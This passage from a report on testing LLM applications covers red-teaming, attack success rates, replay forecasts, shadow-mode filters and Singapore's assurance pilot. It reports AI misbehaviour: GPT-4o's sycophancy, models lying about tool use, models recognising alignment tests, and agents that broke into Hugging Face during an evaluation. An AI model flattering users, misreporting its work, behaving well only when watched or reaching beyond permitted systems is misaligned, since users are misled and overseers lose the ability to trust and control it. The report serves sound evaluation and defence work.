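During development and red-teaming, some attacks succeeded because of faults in the surrounding software rather than a classifier's mistake. The researchers therefore recommend testing the installation from end to end. This gives the airline another reason to red-team the version it will release instead of a laboratory copy of its filter.

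### Fixed attacks and testers who adapt

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks collected before the test. It is easy to run and gives comparable results, but it usually makes a system look safer than it is. The developer may have trained or adjusted the filter on those attacks or similar ones. The people who wrote them also couldn't see how this filter would respond, whereas a real attacker can learn from each refusal. Papers on several defences reported almost no successful attacks, but those defences failed most of the time when researchers designed new attacks to get around them.

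In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios, revising its approach after each reply. The attacker succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on its first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time within 15 rounds. Some of this increase comes from having more attempts, because an attack with a 1 percent chance of success would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts 14 percent of the time, even without adapting. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much the attacker gained by adapting, but it does show that testing a single attempt reveals little about a determined attacker.

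Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so an airline that used only one automated attacker could miss more than half of the attacks a mixed group would find.

Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of test. They first compared versions of their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, where the best version let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks. That figure does not predict how often an attacker who studies the probe will succeed. They then had people attack the finished system. Saving the human testers for the finished system was sensible, because paying new testers for every small change would be too expensive.

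A fixed set of attacks is more informative when the system fails it than when it passes. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a publicly available jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged, and that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. The airline should run every attack it knows of before each release, because a single failure is enough to delay the release and takes almost no effort to find.

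### Can a filter be a security boundary?

Security engineers call a control a security boundary if an attacker can't cross it without finding a flaw in it. The booking tool that takes a passenger's identity from her login is meant to be one. Critics argue that probabilistic guardrails such as classifiers don't qualify, because they will let some attacks through even when they work as intended. If a filter misses 1 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders reply that using several layers makes each success harder, and that failed attempts give the operator a chance to notice the attacker and respond.

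The expert attacks on the cascade support the critics, as do more recent tests of AI agents. Gray Swan, a safety company, measured how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over an agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, to 94.3 percent for an open NVIDIA model, the worst. If each batch of 15 attacks had an independent 2.3 percent chance of success, an attacker who ran 100 batches would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

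That assumption may well be wrong, because some tasks may be much easier to attack than others. Jain and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3 percent of the time overall but 60 percent of the time in one scenario, where attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded only 7 percent of the time. When tasks differ this much, an attacker gains less from repetition than the simple calculation suggests, but more from choosing the right task. The airline should look at the results for each task that can do damage, since a low average success rate for attacks won't help if the task that issues refunds is easy to attack.

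There is good evidence that guardrails can make attacks more expensive, but that many don't add much expense. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attackers that adapt as they try to extract a model's hidden reasoning. These attackers succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran this test itself and changed both the model and the safeguards, so the results don't show which change helped.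 A 0.2 percent success rate would still worry the critics if one success did serious damage.

Evidence about detection and response is thinner. In Anthropic's bounty programme, any user who met the 5 percent limit and sent 1,000 queries had at least 50 refusals, which ought to be enough for an operator to notice. But an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, and the vulnerability counts don't show how many testers a provider would have banned before they succeeded. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which a published universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example parameters, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. This result depends on attackers needing weeks of help from the model, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much harder to make when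 a few requests are enough or the harm happens quickly.

The airline faces both situations. A single successful attack can expose a stranger's travel plans, and no later response can undo that, so the airline needs the login check and shouldn't rely on a filter. With fraudulent refunds, the limit of $2,000 a day gives staff time to react. A fraudster with a working method can take about $2,000 before they stop the payments if they review refunds every morning, but $60,000 if they review them once a month. The airline should therefore have the red team run its successful methods on the test copy without warning the staff, and record how long the staff take to notice.

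## Field studies of how organisations test their applications

The most detailed public account of how organisations test their applications comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised it with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

### The Singapore pilot

The organisers matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 testing firms, one of which only gave advice. Each application had an outside tester, who had to test the application and not just its model. According to AI Verify Foundation, nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. The pilot therefore mostly examined systems that people were already using, although the same methods would work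 before release. Twelve applications served internal staff and five served customers or the public. Only three used a model to direct an agent, so the pilot offers little guidance on testing an assistant that issues refunds.

Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Fifteen of the 17 tested for inaccurate or incomplete answers, nine for breaches of rules specific to their business, and nine for unsafe content. Five tested for unfair bias, five for risks to their reputation, three for security risks, and three for disclosure of private data. Some deployers rated risks as high priority but did not test them during the pilot.

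Testers could combine several kinds of test data. They simulated unusual but harmless situations in ten cases, used application-specific data in nine, red-teamed the application in seven and ran standard benchmarks in five. The report's summary ranks application-specific data first, but its chart ranks simulation first. Testers used the benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content, not for questions about a company's own documents.

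Singapore's Changi Airport has a chatbot similar to the airline's assistant, and Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval both tested it. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent typical users, then had a language model write many questions these users might ask. Among other things, it measured the share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered. PRISM Eval used an automated tool to make thousands of attempts to get the chatbot to produce unsafe content.

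Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Few had enough historical records, and those records could need new labels or the removal of personal details. Generating data with a language model also has drawbacks. For a chatbot about road safety, Verify AI had a model write questions from the chatbot's source document. The document will usually answer these questions, so they are a poor test of how the chatbot handles questions the document doesn't cover.

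The report counts the graders twice, with slightly different results:

| Grader | Applications, from the table | Applications, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 14 | 13 |
| Judge model | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed rules | 9 | 10 |
| Measures of text similarity | 5 | – |
| Smaller models | 4 | 4 |

Whichever count is right, most testers used both people and judge models, often with the people checking a sample of the judge's verdicts.

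Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens of thousands or more. The work commonly took the deployer and tester 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks. They spent most of this time deciding what to test and how, and little of it running the tests. An airline that budgets only for the test runs will probably underestimate the cost.

### A hospital checks its summaries at three points

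Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on the tissue. A version of Claude extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and writes a summary that recommends when the patient should return. The recommendation should follow a published American guideline. The hospital hoped to use the application without having a person check every summary.

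Before the pilot, the hospital graded the summaries with a standard score from an open-source tool. Such a score may give every fact in the report the same weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could still get a high score. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, designed a more detailed test.

The hospital first changed the application's instructions so that it also listed the eight facts in a fixed format. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 past reports. SoftServe then compared the application's facts with the experts'. Next, it used a program containing the guideline's rules to work out which recommendation followed from the application's facts. Finally, it compared the application's final recommendation with the experts'.

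A simplified, invented guideline shows why the middle check is useful. Suppose patients should return in three years if they had at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and in seven years otherwise.

| Patient | Facts in the report | Facts the application extracts | Guideline applied to the extracted facts | Application's recommendation | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
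| A | 6 polyps, largest 12 mm | 4 polyps, largest 12 mm | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| B | 6 polyps, largest 6 mm | 4 polyps, largest 6 mm | 7 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 polyps, largest 6 mm | 2 polyps, largest 6 mm | 7 years | 3 years | 7 years |

A test that checks only the final recommendation would pass patient A, even though the application made the same counting error that gives patient B the wrong date. It would fail B and C without showing that the engineers have to improve the extraction of facts for B and the way the model applies the guideline for C.

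SoftServe found recommendations that were right even though some of the extracted facts were wrong. The company suggests that, as with patient A, this is because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. The results are confidential, so outsiders don't know how often this happened.

The intermediate checks also showed that some disagreements were the fault of SoftServe's program, which lacked rules for a few unusual cases. The experts' answers could have contained mistakes too, and SoftServe did not carry out a planned check for contradictions in them during the pilot. The hospital changed the instructions to make the facts visible, which may have slightly changed the application's behaviour. The results would therefore apply only if the hospital kept the new instructions in daily use.

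The test took about 30 hours of staff time. Even a perfect result on 100 reports would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, and the case study acknowledges that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports. It therefore recommends that the application show the source sentence for each fact and send low-confidence cases to a person.

The airline could use the same method for refunds. If its assistant recorded the length of the delay, the cost of the meal and the date of travel before answering, a program could apply the refund policy to those facts and compare the result with the assistant's answer.

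### A search assistant at a real airline

In a separate project with IMDA, Singapore Airlines followed a similar order when testing the search assistant on its public website, which answers travel questions from internal documents. Resaro, the testing company, describes a set of 2,800 questions in its own account, *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. A language model generated about two thirds of them, and the rest were the airline's earlier test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

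Resaro began with the final answers. It split each answer and its reference answer into separate claims, and a judge model looked for matches. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that appear in the reference answer, while recall here is the share of the reference answer's claims that the assistant gave. If the reference contains four claims and the assistant makes three, two of which match, precision is 67 percent and recall is 50 percent. The F1 score combines them:

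F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 57 percent.

Resaro couldn't tell from this score whether the search or the model had caused an error, so it then measured document retrieval and the groundedness of the answers separately.

Resaro acknowledges that the method gives every claim equal weight, so omitting a visa requirement counts the same as omitting a minor detail. It recommends that future testers run each question several times. The questions included no deliberate attacks because Resaro believed the assistant's guardrails already dealt with them. Its account contains no evidence of how well the guardrails work and no scores for the answers.

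### What the organisers did not see

Missing results are also the main limit of the Singapore pilot. The organisers did not ask to see the participants' test results and studied only how they chose risks, designed tests and coped with difficulties. This probably made companies more willing to take part, since none had to publish its failures. To find out whether the tests predicted failures, someone would have to compare each application's results with its later errors in use. The pilot therefore shows that 13 organisations had trouble finding test data, but not whether those that overcame the problem released safer systems.

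The pilot's successor, a continuing programme that the organisers opened in July 2025, has the same limit. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants must publish their methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay with the deployer and the tester unless they agree to share them. The organisers don't certify the application. Testing firms may also use the programme to win customers, which gives them a reason to describe their methods favourably.

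By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group has 13. The new cases include a hiring agent, accounting software that uses agents, and a customer-support chatbot in several languages. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

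IMDA drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (version 1.0, 2026). The kit covers inaccuracy, undesirable content, data leakage, adversarial prompts and biased decisions. Biased decisions were not among the four risks in the 2025 draft. Testers examine the application's final output first, then its components. They check the components even if the output looks right, because a chatbot can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents. Each organisation sets its own pass mark.

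The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. These numbers are reasonable for finding common faults, but an application that passes all 50 prompts could still fail about 6 percent of the time, and one that passes all 200 could fail about 1.5 percent of the time. The kit also repeats Mohiuddin's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for catching rare failures. It focuses on applications that generate text, so the airline would need other guidance for testing refunds.

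### When different testers examine the same model

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. An international network of government institutes that test AI had already found this difficult, even with a simple test.

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9 percent correct, while the Americans measured 96.4 percent. The institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After they aligned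 these settings, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 percent. A company that required 90 percent would have rejected the model on Singapore's first result but not on its second.

On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The model's F1 score was 73.3 percent with the British instructions, 77.5 with the Singaporean ones and 82.7 with the American ones. The American instructions told the model to reason step by step, and the Americans had spent more time refining them. Each score is valid only for the model with that particular set of instructions, so the airline should test with the exact instructions it will release.

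After a second exercise on languages, the network turned to agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests of whether two models, acting as agents, would help with fraud or leak private information. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the dataset at about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The sources that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 tasks, so most of the 1,500 seem to be translations. Translations, like reworded questions, add less information than new tasks would.

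The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other. These rates reflect both safety and competence. In tasks with vague instructions, for instance, an agent failed if it leaked a password, refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tool. The set-up also had very few guardrails, so the rates don't predict how a guarded system would behave.

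The same exercise tested whether two models could carry out cyberattacks, and faults in the test computers appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed. The agents could have completed these tasks another way, but the faults may still have lowered their scores. The airline's testers could wrongly blame the assistant for a failure if their copy of the booking system sometimes crashed. Someone should read the records of failed runs before the engineers change the model's instructions.

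### Surveys of people who build agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents, including some that served millions of users.

Teams relied mainly on people to evaluate 74 percent of the deployed agents. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or A/B tests instead, partly because suitable benchmarks were scarce and expensive to create. Many teams also limited what could go wrong. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams said in interviews that they released agents to their own employees first, since mistakes there did less damage. Some kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade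 would have broken part of the system.

These percentages are only rough guides. Even a random sample of 86 systems would leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points around the 74 percent, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited people through events at Berkeley, an online course and social media, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varied, and the question on acceptable delay got only 53. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

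Two smaller studies from 2026 suggest that evaluation remains difficult. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of programming agents reported unreliable evaluation results and unexpected changes after model updates. Fifteen of the 20 participants worked at large technology companies. All described agents they had helped to build or release, so their accounts may be too favourable.

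*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed younger companies, all connected with one startup accelerator. Of the 50 companies invited, 27 replied. Seven of those had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and only five had dedicated testing staff. The 23 that didn't reply may well have tested even less.

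## How results before release compare with live use

The Singapore pilot did not compare test results with later errors, but a company can do this for its own system. Suppose the airline's assistant gives a wrong deadline in 1 percent of its offline tests. To find out how close this is to the figure for real passengers, the airline can bring a new version into use in stages:

| Method | What happens | What it adds | What it leaves out |
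|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The new version answers recorded messages | Real questions in their real proportions | What the passenger would have done next |
| Shadow deployment | The new version runs on live messages, but nobody receives its output | Today's traffic, with its real load and delays | Passengers' reactions |
| Limited release | A few passengers get the new version's answers | Reactions and consequences | What the old version would have done for the same passengers |
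| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which passengers get which version | A way to separate the version's effect from other causes | Anything the airline doesn't measure |

In a limited release, the airline might give the new version to 1 percent of passengers and track complaints, refunds and requests for a human. If complaints rise, the cause could be the new version or a week of snow. A randomised comparison helps separate the two because the snow affects both groups. The airline should randomly assign passengers rather than individual messages, since otherwise both versions could answer the same person in one conversation.

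Detecting a small effect takes many people. If 2.0 percent of passengers complain about the old version and 2.2 percent about the new one, the airline needs about 80,000 passengers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Some of those passengers will receive wrong answers during the test, so the airline should start with methods that nobody outside the company notices.

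### Where replay stops working

Suppose an airline passenger asked for a refund last month, the old assistant asked which flight she meant, and she replied "the one on Friday". The airline now replays the conversation with a new version, which finds the flight on its own and asks for her receipt instead. Her recorded reply doesn't answer that question, so using it would test how the new version handles a passenger who ignores what it asks.

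The recording is therefore valid only up to the first answer that would have changed her next message. Testers can replay one answer at a time, keeping the conversation up to that point and discarding the rest. They can also have a language model play the passenger, but then the result depends on how well the model imitates her. Tools cause the same problem. The new version may look up a booking that the old one never opened, so the recording contains no reply to give it, and testers can't let the new version call the real payment server.

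Filters cause a less obvious version of this problem, because blocking one message can change what the user writes next. If a passenger sent five messages about checking in her hunting rifle and a new filter would flag them all, a replay counts five false alarms. In live use, she would have received an apology after the first message and might have reworded it or phoned the airline. Shadow deployment also counts five, because the filter runs without acting on her messages.

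### Forecasts from old conversations

OpenAI has measured how well one-answer replay predicts live behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with one GPT-5 model and had the next model write a new answer at a random point in each. A judge model checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers with each kind was the forecast. After release, the same judge graded the new model's live answers. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models, between August 2025 and March 2026.

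Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | Live rate of the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
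| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a forecast of 10 cases would typically correspond to about 7 or 15 in live use. The forecasts caught a threefold rise in lying about tools. They also predicted a sharp fall in calculator hacking, but the live rate was 21 times higher than forecast.

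One alternative to replay is a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI has long used for launch decisions. These prompts aren't meant to estimate live rates, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Developers can still use them to guess whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among 13 cases in which the live rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

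Replay did much less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model's live use. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate on 11 of 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average by the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Replay was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be, so the developer would have to use the forecasts for all 20.

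OpenAI describes the forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had filed them publicly in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers filed forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method after the release and filed new ones before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. After looking, they corrected two errors, and both corrections made replay look worse. They were open about these changes, but the published figures are not quite predictions made before release.

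For the airline, the most useful finding is that the worst forecasts were wrong mainly because the replay didn't match live use. To separate the possible causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. An exact match would have given the same rates apart from chance, but the rates often differed. Replacing the older conversations with newer ones changed the rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to run the model, which differed from ChatGPT's and has since been changed.

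The airline can do the same check before it tests anything new. It replays last week's conversations through a test copy of last week's assistant and compares the error rates with the live ones. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something in the test copy is wrong, such as an old search index or a missing instruction.

Rates in live use also change over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. An airline that compares a forecast with a single week of live use could therefore mistake a change in the traffic for an error in the forecast.

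### What replay misses

The sample left out all business customers and any conversations with attached files, so it has no cases like a passenger uploading a receipt. It also can't reliably reveal failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

Replay can reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for, because testers start from real conversations and can read the answers without a fixed list of problems to look for. An automated search through replayed answers would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it to users. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers found it in hindsight.

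To test agents, OpenAI had a second model imitate their tools. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair. It picked the imitation 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator lacked these resources and 49.5 percent when it had them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The imitator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have detected more of the imitations.

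A company that has no recorded conversations yet could use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat and predicted the rates of misaligned behaviour in live use of OpenAI's models to within a factor of about three on average. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains mostly short chats. An airline could use it to estimate roughly how often a new assistant will be rude, but could hardly use it to estimate how often the assistant will mishandle refunds.

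### A filter that watches without acting

Anthropic ran its newest weapons classifiers in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, compared with the 0.38 percent Anthropic had reported for the first version.

Most of that improvement may not come from the new design. The paper also gives live refusal rates for the other systems it compares. Its own build of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073 percent. The newest system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The gap between 0.38 and 0.073 percent must have other causes, such as different thresholds or traffic.

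The exchange classifier was set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public test set, but it refused only 0.038 percent of live traffic. The test set therefore overstated the live refusal rate by a factor of 2.6. For the older design, the factor was 1.4. An airline could easily find the opposite, with a higher refusal rate in live use than in testing.

A flag rate includes correct flags, so it differs from the false positive rate. At a flag rate of 0.05 percent, a million messages produce 500 flags. If 50 of them are correct, the false positive rate is about 0.045 percent, and if 400 are correct, it is about 0.01 percent. Someone has to read the flagged messages to find out how many are correct. Even without that review, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05 percent as long as harmful messages are rare. Knowing this upper limit may be enough for a company worried about annoying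 its customers.

The flag rate doesn't show how much a filter misses, since a broken filter that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. The evidence on what Anthropic's system misses comes from people who attacked it, not from its month in shadow mode.

An airline that wants to repeat the exercise needs roughly 770,000 messages, enough to produce about 384 flags, to measure a flag rate of 0.05 percent to within a tenth of its value. It should also count interrupted conversations. If passengers send 20 messages per conversation and the flags are independent, a filter that flags 0.05 percent of messages interrupts about 1 percent of conversations.

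### Checking verdicts without reading the messages

Contracts or privacy rules may forbid employees to read the flagged messages. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) uses a second model to estimate whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is right. The model learns from labelled public examples. In the main setting, it reads both the message and the verdict, but no person sees the message. A stricter variant gives the model only a fingerprint of the message, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with random noise added to make the text hard to recover.

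The researchers had no labelled live traffic, so they used 13 public datasets, held out each in turn as the unknown one, and trained the evaluator on the other 12. Averaged over the datasets, the three guardrails they tested were right in 58 to 69 percent of cases, so an evaluator that trusted every verdict would have been right equally often. GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether the verdicts were right in 76 to 84 percent of cases.

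Smaller evaluators that return a probability were good at ranking the guardrails' verdicts by how likely they were to be correct. The guardrails' overall error rates were 33 to 44 percent, but an operator who accepted only the highest-ranked verdicts could keep 24 to 36 percent of all verdicts with an error rate of at most 10 percent. With the fingerprints, the operator could keep 14 percent of one guardrail's verdicts and less than 2 percent of the other two's at the same error rate. The evaluators' probabilities were inaccurate, however, with an average gap of at least 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

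The airline should be careful with these results because its filter will mostly receive harmless messages and be right far more than 69 percent of the time. When wrong verdicts are rare, most of the verdicts the evaluator marks as doubtful can be correct, just as most of a filter's flags can be false alarms when harmful messages are rare. In the experiments with the weakest guardrail, the two best GPT-5.4 methods improved on blind trust for 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was the only dataset made up entirely of harmless prompts.

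Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the method to rank verdicts, not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. The airline could use it to choose which few hundred conversations to send to a stronger automated check, or to an employee with permission to read them. It shouldn't report the evaluator's average to management as the filter's accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live measurement can also mislead. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

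OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the update was released. The offline test results generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each model before release said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It gave the good test results more weight than the experts' vague unease and released the update.

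The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it judged the updated model by ratings, preferences and usage. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If that training had taught the model to win approval at the user's expense, the change would have shown up in the test as an improvement, and testing with more users would only have made the company more confident in that result.

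The airline could make the same mistake by comparing two assistants on passenger satisfaction. A passenger who is wrongly told she has 60 days to claim will probably be happier than one who is correctly told she has 21, and she will rate the chat weeks before the airline rejects her claim. The comparison therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on how passengers feel at the end of the chat, such as whether the answer agreed with the policy.

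OpenAI monitored early use for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. An airline would benefit from practising such a restoration in advance, because a faulty assistant that issues payments could pay out a lot of money in a day.

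Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B test results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

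The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but OpenAI didn't report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A company that stopped for every such feeling might release very little. A practical compromise is to treat the unease as a reason to look for a measurable fault. For this update, OpenAI could have written a few dozen prompts in which the user is plainly wrong or about to do something rash, and counted how often each version agreed.

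### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as live use or test. It labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from six groups of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

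A model that recognises a test will not necessarily perform differently. It will probably solve a school mathematics problem the same way, for example. Recognition is a greater concern in tests of honesty or obedience, where a model could behave well because it has recognised the test. In one group of such tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in live use. OpenAI states that this kind of recognition has already affected the results of alignment tests, and cites cases involving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

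The evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on test awareness. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If that also applies to thoughts about being tested, counting the models that mention a test will miss some that have noticed it.

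One remedy is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI did for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The airline can apply the idea with little effort by mixing its test conversations with real ones and asking the model to sort them. If the model picks out the tests because every passenger is called Test User and every flight leaves on 1 January, the testers know to change those details.

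### When the test environment leaks

Making tests more realistic also creates a danger, because an agent that can act may reach real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to a technical report OpenAI published the following month.

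In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it then introduced strict controls to fix the weaknesses the incident had exposed. These include stronger isolation of the models and monitoring of all their tool use, with alerts to people who can stop a run. OpenAI paused work that didn't yet comply. It also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model might recognise this kind of test, so the isolation is still needed.

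The isolation therefore needs its own test before any agent runs. An engineer can log in to the test environment and try to reach an outside server, the live booking system and the company's email, using every tool and password the agent will have. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm, so that the people running the test hear about an escape before the victim does. The airline should repeat the check whenever somebody adds a tool, since one forgotten key to the live payment server can turn a simulated fraud into a real one.

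A leak also makes the test results unreliable. If the test copy of the assistant can read the live policy pages, it may correctly answer questions it would have got wrong using only its own documents.

### What incidents cannot show

Public incidents are the most concrete evidence about live systems, and they often involve faults that no content filter would catch. The Air Canada chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page on bereavement fares, but it contained nothing that a filter for jailbreaks or hate speech would flag. Nothing in the system made the two agree. A test that compared each answer with the page it linked to could have found the contradiction.

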